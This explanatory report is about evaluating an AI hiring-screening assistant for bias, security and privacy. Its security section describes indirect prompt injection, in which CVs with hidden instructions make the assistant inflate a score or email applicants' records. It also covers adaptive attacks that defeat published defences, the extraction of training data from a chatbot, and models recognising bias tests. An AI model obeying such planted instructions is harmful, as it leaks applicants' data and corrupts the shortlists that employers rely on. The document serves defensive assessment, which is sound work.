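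Studies that change more than the name find larger gaps. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) had five models estimate a salary for 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés. The versions differed in name, title, pronouns, memberships and descriptive words, but had the same work history, education and skills. Every model's average estimate was higher for men, by 0.98% to 2.82%. Part of the gap came from wording, since the male versions contained words such as "decisive" and the female ones words such as "empathetic". With the same descriptions in both versions, the male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert.

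Bias can also depend on the surrounding instructions. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, added company names, descriptions of company culture and demands such as accepting only the top 10% of candidates to the instructions. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, and according to Keita and colleagues the differences favoured Black and female candidates. Instructions to avoid bias had worked in simple tests but failed in these more realistic ones. With a gap of 12 points, 480 of the 4,000 applicants in group B would gain or lose an interview.

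These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies used different models and a salary estimate can show a small difference that a yes-or-no answer hides. The employer's assistant has a company name, detailed instructions and a selective shortlist, so its setup is closer to the conditions Karvonen and Marks created than to a bare test of names. The models in their study are now old, so the employer should repeat the test on its own assistant, with its own job advertisements, and again after each update.

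Even a good paired test misses the career-gap risk. Both CVs in a pair have the same gaps, so the assistant could treat them alike and still reject group B applicants more often because more of them have gaps. To test for this, the employer needs pairs that differ only in the gap.

Some biases do not follow the usual demographic groups. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, 2025) found that language models favor résumés they wrote themselves. In simulations, candidates who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to reach the shortlist than equally qualified people who wrote their own résumés. Comparing outcomes for men and women would not reveal this bias unless one group used that model more.

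### Whether bias benchmarks predict decisions

A provider may offer a good benchmark score as evidence that its model is fair. Some common benchmarks test whether a model prefers stereotyped sentences to less stereotyped ones, which is a very different task from ranking applicants. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) cites a 2021 comparison of hundreds of trained models that found no reliable correlation between bias measured inside a model and bias in the tasks people used it for. The 2026 paper reports a similar result for decisions.

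Widely used methods for evaluating bias also rank the same models differently, according to *Are Bias Evaluation Methods Biased?* (Berrayana, Rooney and colleagues, 2025). *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for ten methods and ten leading models. An employer looking for the "least biased" model might therefore choose a different one depending on the method used.

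A model may also score well because it recognises the test. Vohra and Ravikiran showed models requests they had received earlier and asked what the requests were for. Without any hint, the models identified openly constructed bias tests 89% of the time. They also ranked otherwise identical applicants equally every time, even when the only difference was a hobby, so the ties do not prove that the models were hiding a preference. The researchers had to mix applicants of different quality to get usable ranking data.

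In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) examined the internals of several open models and found that gender, race and social class affected the models' internal estimate of a person's expertise, even where the outputs showed no gap. When they artificially changed that estimate, the models behaved differently in a hiring task. This does not prove that the models would discriminate in normal use, but a change in instructions might cause the hidden association to affect their outputs.

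Benchmarks can help a provider reject a plainly bad model or notice that an update has made things worse, but they cannot replace a test of the installed assistant.

### What teams can change, and what it costs

The repairs with the fewest drawbacks remove an error without disadvantaging another group. If the provider fixes the text extractor and 40 more qualified people from group B reach the shortlist, group B's true positive rate rises to 60%, the same as group A's. But its selection rate rises only to 15%, and the ratio to 0.75. The employer would still have to explain the remaining gap, perhaps by checking whether the job requires unbroken experience.

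Adding training examples helps when a group is rare in the data, but not when the ratings people gave the examples are biased. Suresh and Guttag argue that the rating process then has to change, which means writing clearer criteria and paying reviewers to start again. Only the provider can retrain the model. Fixing a bias against one group can also create a bias against another, as happened with Amsterdam's welfare model.

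To reduce bias in the model itself, developers can add a fairness condition to its training, though this usually makes it somewhat less accurate. Karvonen and Marks instead removed signals of race and gender from the models' internal calculations. This reduced the gaps to below 2.5 percentage points in every test, and usually below one, while largely preserving performance. An employer that rents a model over the internet cannot use this method, because it has no access to those calculations.

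Lowering the cut-off score for group B would immediately raise the ratio of its selection rate to group A's. If the shortlist must stay at 1,760 people, equalizing the selection rates would mean moving 144 places from group A to group B, and reaching a ratio of 0.80 would mean moving about 53. Some people in group A would lose a place to someone with a lower score, and US law bars employers from using different cut-offs by race or sex. Lowering the cut-off for everyone avoids the legal problem but gives recruiters more applications to read.

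Roy and colleagues found that asking for numerical scores generally distinguished better from worse qualifications more reliably than asking for pass-or-fail judgements. Where the assistant compares applicants, the provider can run each comparison with the applicants in both orders, which doubles the number of requests. Hiding names also takes little effort, but memberships, languages and descriptive words can still reveal an applicant's background.

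**The decision process.** Many employers rely on recruiters to correct the assistant. *BiasLab* (2026) reports an experiment in which people chose candidates from different racial groups equally often without AI, but followed a racially biased AI's preferences up to 90% of the time. Recruiters are therefore more likely to catch errors if they judge an application before they see its score. Doing this for every application would use up most of the time the assistant saves. Reviewing a random sample of 500 rejected applications this way would take about 42 hours a year and give the employer evidence about applicants it otherwise never sees.

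## Finding security vulnerabilities

Ordinary applications reveal little about security, so testers looking for vulnerabilities start by considering what an attacker might want and how they could get it. Three public resources help: an attack taxonomy from NIST, a ranking of weaknesses from the non-profit foundation OWASP, and a catalogue of attackers' techniques from the research organisation MITRE.

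### How NIST sorts attacks

NIST's taxonomy *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, March 2025) classifies attacks by the type of system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goal, capabilities, access and knowledge. It separates predictive systems, which output a class or a number, from generative ones, which produce text or images.

| Attack | What the attacker does | Stage | Example in hiring |
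|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Alters an input so that a predictive model misjudges it | In use | An applicant adjusts a CV to fool a statistical ranking model |
| Poisoning | Tampers with the training data or the model | Training | Someone plants CVs in the training data so that a certain phrase later earns a high score |
| Privacy attack | Extracts information about the training data or the model | Mostly in use | Someone works out whether a person's CV was in the training data |
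| Supply-chain attack | Tampers with a component from another company | Before release or during an update | The provider installs an altered copy of a language model |
| Direct prompt injection | Types instructions that override the developer's | In use | A recruiter gets the assistant to show applications for another department |
| Indirect prompt injection | Puts instructions in material that the model reads while working for someone else | In use | An applicant uploads a CV with hidden instructions |

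An attacker may want to stop a system working (availability), make it produce wrong results (integrity) or obtain information (privacy). For generative systems, the taxonomy adds misuse, getting the system to help with something its provider forbids. Indirect prompt injection appears under the first three goals. The CV that makes the assistant email out records is a privacy attack and fits the entry "compromising connected resources" in NIST's index. The CV that makes the system give it a top score is an integrity attack.

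None of the employer's six risks is an attack on availability. An attacker could submit a CV that keeps the assistant processing endlessly on the day applications close, delaying everyone behind it in the queue. Going through the goals one by one has therefore added a seventh risk.

An attacker who can inspect a model (a "white-box" attack) has an easier job than one who sees only its answers ("black-box"). Applicants see even less, because the assistant never shows them their scores. But if the provider built its product on a model that anyone can download, an attacker can practise on a private copy. Attacks that work on one model also often work on another, so keeping the model's name secret gives little protection.

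The taxonomy leaves out faults that occur without an attacker, such as a text extractor dropping a column. It also doesn't recommend how much risk to accept, because that depends on how the system is used.

The 2025 edition also devotes less than a page to agents. NIST (2026) released a draft successor, SP 2400-102, on 9 November 2026, which concentrates on attacks on agents and indexes them separately. The draft uses "SI", for super intelligence, where the 2025 edition uses "AI". NIST is taking comments until 18 December 2026, so the entries may still change. The new index matters for the screening assistant because the assistant acts through a database and an email account, but the employer's register should cite the 2025 entries and note the draft until the final version appears.

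### Why the assistant may obey a CV

*The Hidden Cost of Prompt Injection Defense* (2026) traces indirect prompt injection to the way language models receive text. When a model screens job applicants, it receives the employer's instructions and the applicant's CV as one piece of natural-language text, with no reliable separation between them, so it may treat any sentence as a command.

Programmers solved a similar problem in databases. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a web form, and a badly written program runs it. Programmers prevent this by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never runs the data. Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo told ReversingLabs that language models have no equivalent remedy, and that every defence makes a successful attack less likely but not impossible. Steve Wilson, who founded the OWASP list, said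 in the same article that prompt injection had at first seemed like SQL injection, something developers could largely prevent by being careful, but that he now regards it as unavoidable.

The security expert Bruce Schneier went further in August 2025, writing, "We have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks" (quoted in Willison, 2025). These are experts' judgements, and models have become harder to fool since then. But none of the three resources describes a defence that removes the problem, so the employer should plan for some attacks to succeed.

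An injection can also persist after the CV that contained it is deleted. If the assistant saves notes on an applicant and rereads them later, instructions copied into those notes can affect future sessions.

### OWASP's ranking and the incidents behind it

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) published the third edition of its Top 10 for Large Language Model (LLM) Applications in August 2026. Unlike NIST's taxonomy, the list ranks weaknesses by importance.

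| 2026 | 2025 | Weakness | In the screening assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Prompt injection | A CV contains instructions |
| 2 | 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | Applicants' addresses reach a stranger |
| 3 | 6 | Excessive agency | The assistant can read and email more than its task needs |
| 4 | 3 | Supply chain | The provider installs a tampered component |
| 5 | 4 | Data and model poisoning | Planted CVs influence later scores |
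| 6 | 10 | Unbounded consumption | Huge files run up the employer's bill |
| 7 | 9 | Misinformation | The notes credit an applicant with a degree they lack |
| 8 | 7 | Hidden context exposure | An applicant obtains the scoring instructions |
| 9 | 8 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | A search by similarity returns records it should not |
| 10 | 5 | Improper output handling | Other software runs code that appears in the notes |

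Earlier editions relied only on practitioners' judgement. For this one, the project tested that judgement "against thousands of real-world incidents", Wilson said in the announcement by OWASP (2026). According to ReversingLabs, the project collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms from AI. Software classifiers then sorted 6,639 of the records. The other 1,075, or 14%, lacked enough detail to sort.

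The vote of several hundred practitioners counts for three-quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one-quarter. The project leaders kept most of the weight on the vote so that one noisy year of data could not override the practitioners' experience. They consider one-quarter enough to move an entry by a tier when the vote and the incidents disagree widely.

The gap between practitioners' rankings and the incident record was widest on misinformation. Practitioners ranked it near the bottom, but it was near the top in the incident record, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026). OWASP attributes this to models' wrong answers now often leading straight to an action by other software, where they once stayed in a chat window. Misinformation rose two places in the list. The choice of sources may also have contributed to the gap, since a database of AI harms will contain many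 false statements by chatbots that nobody would report as a security flaw.

Prompt injection, by contrast, came first in the vote but would have missed the top ten on incidents alone. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) quotes OWASP's explanation: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". That may be true, but the incident count cannot confirm it, because the count would be just as low if attackers seldom tried prompt injection or victims seldom noticed it. Public vulnerability databases also mainly cover software that many organisations use, so a weakness in how one employer connected its AI assistant to its email would rarely get an entry.

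Labelling could also account for part of the gap. *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽* (Eric, 2026) describes an OWASP diagram that sorts the ten entries into points of entry, amplifiers that make an attack worse, and impacts. The malicious CV involves one of each. Prompt injection lets the attacker in, excessive agency makes the email possible, and sensitive information disclosure is the result. If a classifier gives each incident only one label, it may file this case under the leak, which is the part that victims see and report. The count for prompt injection would then be low partly because of how incidents are labelled.

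Prompt injection ranks first largely because of the vote. If OWASP had taken a weighted average of ranks, a weakness that came first in the vote and eleventh by incidents would score 3.5 (0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11). Sensitive information disclosure, on which Invicti reports full agreement, would score 2 if it came second in both, and would lead the list. The project must therefore have combined more detailed measures than ranks, or applied its own judgement.

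Excessive agency, which rose from sixth place to third, also ranks closely in the vote and the incidents. For an assistant with a database and an email account, that is more useful to know than the order of the top two. The employer can use the ten entries as a checklist and order them to suit its own system. It should record which edition it used, because OWASP's main page for the list still showed the 2025 edition as the latest when Eric checked days after the new one came out.

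### What MITRE ATLAS adds

MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, maintains ATLAS, a public knowledge base of attacks on AI systems. Its main unit is the technique, a specific way of attacking. ATLAS groups techniques under tactics, the attacker's intermediate aims, such as gathering information about the target, getting in, and taking data out. Case studies show how attackers or researchers combined techniques in a particular attack.

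The attack with the malicious CV might start when the attacker learns from the job advertisement that software reads the applications. The attacker then uploads the CV, the assistant searches the database on the attacker's behalf, and the records leave by email. From this sequence, the employer can see several points where it could notice or stop the attack. OWASP's list would identify one or more of the weaknesses involved, but not the order of events.

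ATLAS also grades the evidence for each technique. "Feasible" means the technique has worked in research, "demonstrated" means a red team or similar exercise has made it work on a realistic system, and "realized" means an attacker has used it in an incident. The grade belongs in the register beside the likelihood estimate, so that a sceptical manager can see whether anyone has done this before. It doesn't measure how often attackers succeed, because a technique can get the top grade from a single incident, and one graded only "feasible" may become common within months.

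### A threat model of the screening assistant

A threat model applies such lists to one system. It records what is worth attacking, where an attacker can get in, and where the trust boundaries are. A trust boundary is a place where input from people the employer does not trust reaches parts of the system that act with the employer's authority.

| Question | Answer for the assistant |
|---|---|
| What are the assets? | 10,000 applicants' records; the honesty of the shortlist; the employer's email account; the scoring instructions |
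| Where can an attacker get in? | The upload form; earlier applications and saved notes; recruiters' accounts; updates from the provider and its suppliers |
| Where are the trust boundaries? | Between the upload form and the text extractor; between the model and the database; between the model and the email service; between the employer and the provider |
| Who might attack? | An applicant who wants an interview; a thief who wants personal data; a company that wants to know which of its staff are looking for work; a recruiter misusing access |
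| What is the worst outcome? | All 10,000 records leave in one event, or over months without anyone noticing |

The most likely attacker is an applicant who hides a request for a top score in a CV. This takes little skill, and the applicant may be copying a tip from the internet, but each success takes a shortlist place from an honest applicant. A data thief is rarer but more harmful. Thieves are also more patient, and they can upload any number of CVs under invented names because they don't need to apply sincerely.

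That last point undermines a figure in the employer's register. The row for emailed records lists five malicious CVs a year and one expected leak in ten years, so each malicious CV has a 2% chance of causing a leak. If attempts are independent, a thief who uploads 100 CVs has an 87% chance of causing at least one leak (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). The limit of 20 records per CV still helps, since 100 CVs would expose only 40 people on average. But the employer should add a daily limit and replace "once in ten years" with a figure that allows for an attacker who keeps trying.

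Eric points out that attacks in OWASP's diagram move inwards from the points of entry, while the defence starts from the impacts and works outwards. The employer would therefore first decide that nobody may extract the database in bulk, then examine every way that could happen. This keeps a team from spending its whole budget on the upload form and forgetting that the provider can also access the data.

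### What attack tests can establish

The employer can test for attacks through the upload form on a copy of the assistant that contains invented applicants and can send email only to an internal address. A tester uploads different kinds of malicious CVs and counts how often the assistant sends an email containing another person's details.

Suppose a tester makes 300 attempts and none succeeds. If the true success rate were *p*, the probability of 300 failures in a row would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. That probability falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%, so at the usual 95% confidence level the tester can rule out only success rates above about 1%. Dividing three by the number of attempts approximates this limit, so ruling out rates above 0.1% would take about 3,000 attempts without a success.

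This result would just satisfy a provider that had set a limit of one successful attack in 100. A single success in 300 would not, because rates up to about 1.6% would then remain plausible. How well a system that only just meets the limit protects an employer depends on how persistent the attacker is. At a success rate of 1%, an attacker who makes 300 attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). If the employer receives only five malicious CVs a year, the same system would let one through about every 20 years, even before recruiters check the emails.

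The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent and resemble what real attackers will do. If the tester uses 30 different attacks ten times each, and repeating an attack nearly always gives the same result, the test provides little more evidence than 30 attempts would and rules out only rates above about 10%.

Real attackers change their methods when they fail. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks, adapting its attacks to each defence. The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates near zero, but they had largely tested against fixed sets of known attacks. The models in the study are now old, but testing a newer model only against last year's attacks still doesn't measure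 how well it resists attackers who adapt.

Wilson told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their techniques faster than models are learning to detect them. A test that finds no vulnerabilities therefore loses value over time, and loses it immediately if the provider updates the model. NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that extends Gödel's reasoning about the limits of mathematics to AI, and presented it as support for continuously monitoring and updating the security of AI systems. The employer can rerun its attacks after every update and add any new kind of attack that appears in ATLAS or its own logs.

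### What red teams find

Red teaming, in which people or programs try to make a system misbehave, is better for finding weaknesses than for estimating how often an attack works. The fullest account from a large company is *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, by Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues at Microsoft (2025). By October 2024, their team had tested over 100 products in more than 80 operations.

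They found that attackers rarely need advanced mathematics. Researchers often calculate the exact change to an input that will fool a model, but simpler methods, such as rewording a request or placing text in an image, were often enough in practice. The team also advises testers to examine the whole system. One video-processing product was vulnerable through an outdated software component with a well-known flaw, unrelated to the model. The screening assistant's text extractor could have a similar flaw, which would let a malicious file take over the server before the language model processed any text. An employer that tested only for prompt injection would miss this flaw.

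Microsoft's team distinguishes red teaming from benchmarking. A benchmark gives comparable scores on known problems, while a red team looks for harms that nobody has yet written a test for. The team uses its own tool to try thousands of variations, but relies on people to decide which harms matter in a given setting. For example, a tester who has worked in recruitment might think of a company that wants to identify disloyal staff, while one without that experience would probably think only of identity theft.

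The paper is a company's description of its own work, with no success rates and no count of weaknesses that appeared after the team had finished. It is therefore good evidence of what red teams find, but it doesn't show how much they miss. The paper acknowledges that no amount of testing will make a system completely secure. The aim is instead to make attacks cost more than they are worth, through repeated rounds of attack and repair.

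### Limiting the damage when an attack succeeds

OWASP's central advice is that developers should assume someone will eventually fool the model, and restrict what it may do and where its output can go. To reduce the risk of excessive agency, this means giving an agent fewer tools, with fewer functions and narrower permissions, according to Infosecurity Magazine's summary of OWASP's list. Dave Hayes of the software company FusionAuth told ReversingLabs that this is more dependable than training a model to resist, because whether a model obeys a malicious instruction is a matter of probability, while ordinary software can enforce a permission every time.

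The following controls would protect the assistant to different degrees.

| Control | Emailed records | Inflated score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The part that reads CVs can open only the current applicant's records | Prevents a bulk leak through the CV | No effect | The assistant cannot compare applicants with past ones |
| Emails use fixed wording and go only to the address on the application form | Removes the means of sending records | No effect | Less personal messages |
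| The database limits the records it releases each day | Slows a patient thief | No effect | Busy days may reach the limit |
| A recruiter approves each email | Stops some leaks, if the recruiter reads closely | No effect | About 40 emails each working day |
| A recruiter reads each shortlisted CV before seeing its score | No effect | Exposes applicants who clearly lack the qualifications | About 147 hours a year for 1,760 CVs at five minutes each |

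The first two controls are the most worthwhile because they work even against entirely new attacks and don't depend on a recruiter's attention. With these in place, the employer could treat the approval of emails as a second line of defence and stop relying on the untested estimate that recruiters catch nine in ten.

Larry Maccherone of the software company Lumenize doubts that more gates will make agents secure. He argues in the ReversingLabs article that nobody can approve an agent's behaviour in advance, because it changes slightly on every run. He wants companies to detect failures quickly and let the system adapt instead. He also thinks that restricting agents too much will leave them less able to repair their own weaknesses. He is right about detection, and the employer should log every database search and raise an alarm when one CV triggers many searches. But a screening assistant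 doesn't need to repair itself, and a permission that blocks access to other people's records works however the agent behaves.

Filters that look for suspicious CVs can also flag honest applicants, which attack tests do not measure. Suppose a filter catches 90% of malicious CVs and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. Each year it would flag about 100 honest applicants and four or five attackers, so about 96% of the people flagged would be honest. Rejecting them automatically would be unfair, and it could also introduce bias if CVs from one group more often had an unusual layout. Someone should read the flagged CVs, and the employer should compare how often the filter flags each group.

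The assistant's job is to award scores, so the employer needs other controls against the inflated score. Before the model reads the CV, the employer can remove any text that a human reader could not see, but an applicant can also put a request for a high score in plain sight. Until models reliably ignore such requests, somebody has to check shortlisted applicants' qualifications against their original CVs.

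## Finding privacy risks

The screening assistant can harm applicants' privacy even if nobody attacks it, so the employer has to trace their data through ordinary use and identify the privacy risks AI adds at each step.

### Which privacy risks AI changes

In *Deepfakes, Phrenology, Surveillance, and More! A Taxonomy of AI Privacy Risks*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2023) started from legal scholar Daniel Solove's 2006 general taxonomy of privacy and compared it with 321 incidents from AIAAIC, a public database, in which AI products had put people's privacy at risk. They counted a risk as created by AI if the technology made the harm possible, as with a fake pornographic video generated from someone's photograph, and as worsened by AI if the harm could have happened anyway but AI increased its scale, scope, frequency or intensity.

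| Risk | Incidents | Effect of AI | Example in hiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion into someone's physical space | 160 | Worsens | A webcam watches candidates at home during a test |
| Surveillance | 150 | Worsens | A tool records every keystroke in that test |
| Exclusion: people get no notice or control | 149 | Worsens | Referees never learn that the database holds their details |
| Identification | 124 | Creates new forms | A tool finds an applicant's anonymous accounts from a photograph |
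| Aggregation: combining data to draw conclusions | 49 | Creates new forms | The assistant guesses an illness from a career gap |
| Disclosure: improper sharing | 45 | Creates and worsens | The employer passes such guesses to another company |
| Secondary use: a new purpose without consent | 39 | Worsens | The provider trains a model on CVs sent for one job |
| Physiognomy: judging character from looks or voice | 27 | Creates | A video interview tool rates honesty by voice |
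| Increased accessibility | 23 | Worsens | The provider publishes a collection of CVs for research |
| Distortion: false information about people | 20 | Creates new forms | Someone fakes a recording of an applicant |
| Exposure of what people normally conceal | 17 | Creates new forms | The notes reveal a suspected pregnancy |
| Insecurity: careless protection of data | 17 | Worsens | A model reproduces details from its training CVs |

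The counts add up to more than 321 because one incident can involve several risks. Physiognomy is the only category that Solove's taxonomy lacked.

AI created or worsened the risk in 298 incidents (93%) and made no meaningful difference in the other 23. Some risks are often the same with or without AI. In 76 of the 149 exclusion cases, the problem was that a company secretly used people's data, which it could have done with older software. Ordinary security mistakes caused 12 of the 17 insecurity cases, including a break-in at the camera company Verkada. An employer that looks only for problems specific to AI would miss these problems.

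The 93% probably overstates how often AI matters, because people are less likely to report an ordinary data leak to a database of AI incidents. The two coders agreed closely on the type of risk when they labelled 65 cases independently (0.94 on average, where 1 is complete agreement). But they decided AI's effect in each case by discussing it, so nobody has tested whether other coders would also reach 93%.

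Lee and colleagues checked 69 of the 685 AIAAIC cases without a privacy label and found privacy risks in 11. If the rest are similar, about 109 unlabelled cases involve privacy, and a search by label would miss roughly a quarter of the relevant incidents. The employer should therefore search for "recruitment" and "CV" as well as the privacy label.

One aggregation case is a start-up that scanned thousands of social media posts to estimate whether a prospective babysitter might abuse drugs or bully people. The assistant's guess about an illness also counts as aggregation, whether right or wrong, whereas its category in the MIT taxonomy depends on whether it is right.

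The incidents date from 2023 or earlier, before many companies used agents. In October 2026 the benchmarking consortium MLCommons published a draft list of 25 privacy risks from agents, in five domains (Rijo, 2026, *MLCommons catalogues 25 privacy risks posed by AI agents*). MLCommons plans to base benchmarks on the list and publish them in 2027. The assistant is an agent that searches a database and sends emails, so the employer should add the list to its sources once the draft is final.

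### Following an application from upload to deletion

LINDDUN, a method from the Belgian university KU Leuven, helps a team find where privacy risks arise in a system. The team draws a diagram of the data flow and checks each part for seven kinds of threat, whose initials form the method's name. Wuyts (2023) describes how the team models the system, looks for threats, deals with them, reflects on the work and then starts again.

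| Threat | Meaning | Example for the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Linking | Someone can connect two pieces of data about a person | The assistant connects a new application with a rejection from 2023 |
| Identifying | Someone can work out whose data it is | A recruiter recognises a nameless CV by its unusual career |
| Non-repudiation | A person cannot deny having done something | A log proves that an employee applied elsewhere |
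| Detecting | Someone can tell that data about a person exists | The upload form answers "this address is already registered" |
| Data disclosure | Data reaches people who do not need it | Every manager can read every applicant's notes |
| Unawareness | People do not know what happens to their data | Applicants do not know that the assistant writes notes |
| Non-compliance | The organisation breaks the law or its own policy | CVs remain after the promised deletion date |

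In the detecting example, a manager who types a colleague's email address into the form learns, without any data being leaked, that the colleague is looking for another job.

According to *Privacy Threat Modeling Frameworks*, most companies think mainly of data disclosure and non-compliance. The employer can avoid this narrow focus by asking about all seven threats at every step of the data flow, which now has to continue past the hiring decision.

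| Step | What happens to the data | What to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Upload | **Collected:** CV, contact details, referees' names | Does the form demand a birth date or photograph that the job does not require? |
| Text extraction | **Retained:** a temporary copy of the file | When does the extractor delete it? |
| Database search | **Collected:** the person's earlier applications | Should an old rejection affect a new score? |
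| Scoring | **Shared** with the provider; **inferred:** skills, perhaps also age, health or religion | Which conclusions does the job require? |
| Reading | **Shared** with recruiters | Who can see the notes, and for which jobs? |
| Email | **Shared** with the email service | Does the message repeat anything from the notes? |
| After the decision | **Retained:** CV, notes, logs and backups, perhaps a training set | Who still needs each copy, and until when? |
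| Deletion | **Removed** from the database | Which copies remain elsewhere? |

Checking for seven threats at each of eight steps makes 56 questions, most of which take only a sentence to answer. NIST demonstrates this on a flow of genetic samples. When a laboratory sends a sample to a technician known to work on a particular disease, the choice of technician could link the donor to that disease. NIST gives a reason for dismissing each of the other threats at that step. Identification, for instance, is not a threat there because the work requires a sample that staff can match to its donor. The employer should record its reasons in the same way, since a later change to the assistant may invalidate them.

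The scoring step needs the most attention because it produces information that the applicant never gave. A graduation year suggests an age, and volunteer work at a mosque suggests a religion. A reviewer can find such guesses by comparing a sample of notes with the CVs and marking every statement about the applicant that is not in the CV. If 6 of 200 notes mention a possible illness, the assistant probably makes such a guess for between 140 and 640 of the year's 10,000 applicants. The model could also lower a score without writing down the reason, so the employer should combine this check with the paired CVs it uses to test for bias.

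The NIST Privacy Framework helps an organisation decide what to do about the privacy risks it has found. According to Pogorelec, version 1.1 groups privacy work into five functions: identifying data and risks, assigning responsibility, managing how the organisation uses data, communicating with people about it, and protecting the data. An organisation describes its current practice in one profile and its target in another, then uses the differences to list the changes it needs to make. The employer's current profile might record that the provider receives whole CVs and keeps them indefinitely. Its target profile might have the provider receive only education and work history, and delete both after 30 days. The framework also has tiers for judging whether the organisation has enough staff and procedures to reach its target. It is voluntary and much less specific than LINDDUN about where to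 look for risks, so the two work best together.

### Memorisation and membership inference

If the provider trains a model on the employer's CVs, the model may reproduce passages from them (memorisation). Lee Luda, a Korean chatbot described in the 2023 taxonomy by Lee and colleagues, revealed names, nicknames and home addresses from the private conversations used to train it. Someone could also work out whether a particular person's data was in the training set (membership inference), which would reveal that the person had applied for a job.

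In 2023, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat one word forever. It eventually began producing other text, and for about $200 the researchers extracted more than 10,000 passages of its training data, some with personal contact details. The model is too old for this result to indicate how much current models leak. But the experiment shows testers that a model can reveal training data even when it seems not to in normal conversation, as ChatGPT had.

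The provider can measure memorisation in its own model by planting invented CVs. Suppose it adds 100 to the training data, each with a random six-digit reference number. After training, it gives the model the beginning of each CV and counts how often the model completes the number correctly. A guess has a one-in-a-million chance of being right, so even one correct number is strong evidence of memorisation. The provider should plant some CVs once and others ten times, because models memorise repeated text more easily. Referees may be at greater risk than most applicants because their details can appear in many CVs.

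Membership inference is harder to carry out on large language models. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes and colleagues (2025) trained models with up to a billion parameters to test strong attacks. In realistic settings, the attacks scored below 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Those models were small by current standards, and an attack with a low average score can still easily identify a few unusual people.

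Even a weak attack can do harm. Suppose 20 of a company's 1,000 staff have applied for jobs elsewhere, their applications were used to train a model, and the company attacks the model to find out who they are. An attack that detects 10% of the people in the training data and wrongly flags 1% of the others would identify two of the applicants and about ten staff who never applied. The company might then pass over all twelve for promotion.

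Memorisation also affects what deletion means in law. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, issued Opinion 28/2024 on AI models in December 2024. Under the opinion, a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting that data, or of obtaining it through queries, is insignificant. Regulators assess this case by case, considering all the means someone is reasonably likely to use. If the assistant's model fails this test, the GDPR applies to the model itself, and deleting a CV from the database is not enough. A company that deploys someone else's model should also check, to an appropriate degree, whether the developer trained it lawfully. The employer should therefore ask the provider for its extraction tests as well as its privacy policy.

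### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy limits how much one person's data can affect a trained model. Developers usually achieve it by capping the influence of each training example and adding random noise. Let *D* and *D′* be two data sets that differ only in one person's data, *M* the training method, and *S* any set of models it could produce. The method is differentially private if

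Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] + δ

holds for every such pair and every *S*. A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger protection, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for exceptions to the e^ε limit.

Suppose δ is zero and an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that an applicant's CV was in the training data. Training with the CV is at most e^ε times as likely to produce any given model as training without it, so examining the model can raise the attacker's odds from 1:1 to at most e^ε:1. For ε = 1, the limit is 2.72:1, or a probability of 73%.

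| ε | Maximum certainty, starting from 50% | Maximum certainty, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 73% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 88% | 7% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 97% |

These are upper limits, and real attacks may achieve much less. A model advertised as differentially private with ε = 8 may resist every known attack, but the mathematical guarantee accounts for little of that resistance. In the example of the suspicious company, ε = 1 would limit an attack with a 1% false alarm rate to detecting 2.7% of the people in the data. On average, the attack would find at most about 0.5 real applicants, along with ten false names.

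The employer should also ask what the provider counts as one person's data. If the guarantee covers single CVs, it is weaker for someone who appears in several. For a referee named in five CVs, the combined ε is 5 instead of 1, which raises the maximum certainty from 73% to over 99%.

Differential privacy is also easy to get wrong. A specialist who blogs as Ted writes that companies once had to hire an expert for weeks or months to find out whether it could work, and that language models have made it much easier to try. But he finds that these models write poor privacy-critical code without careful supervision. An error in the added noise may go unnoticed because the trained model would still work.

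The guarantee does not cover the guessed illness, because the assistant guesses it from a CV in its input and not from its training data. Lee and colleagues make the same point about federated learning, a method that trains a model without gathering the raw data in one place. A developer could use it to build a program that claims to recognise criminals by their faces, and the program would be just as objectionable as one trained on data gathered in one place.

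### How practitioners look for privacy risks

The fullest account of everyday privacy work predates most current products. Lee, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *I Don’t Know If We’re Doing Good*, interviewed 35 practitioners at 25 companies that make AI products for consumers. In explaining what privacy meant for their product, 14 practitioners mentioned insecure data and ten mentioned identification, but only three mentioned surveillance and two mentioned secondary use. None discussed the possibility that someone could reconstruct training data from a model.

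Nineteen of the 35 named compliance with laws and policies as a reason for doing privacy work, nine named business interests, and five named social responsibility. Eighteen had received privacy training from their company, but it was often too general to help with their product. Seven described career incentives that worked against privacy, such as rewards for delivering quickly. Four said they could not see the whole path that data took. One of them, a product director for a job-matching tool, said that "sometimes the data is leaving your AWS account, sometimes it's not", which made the true risk hard to judge.

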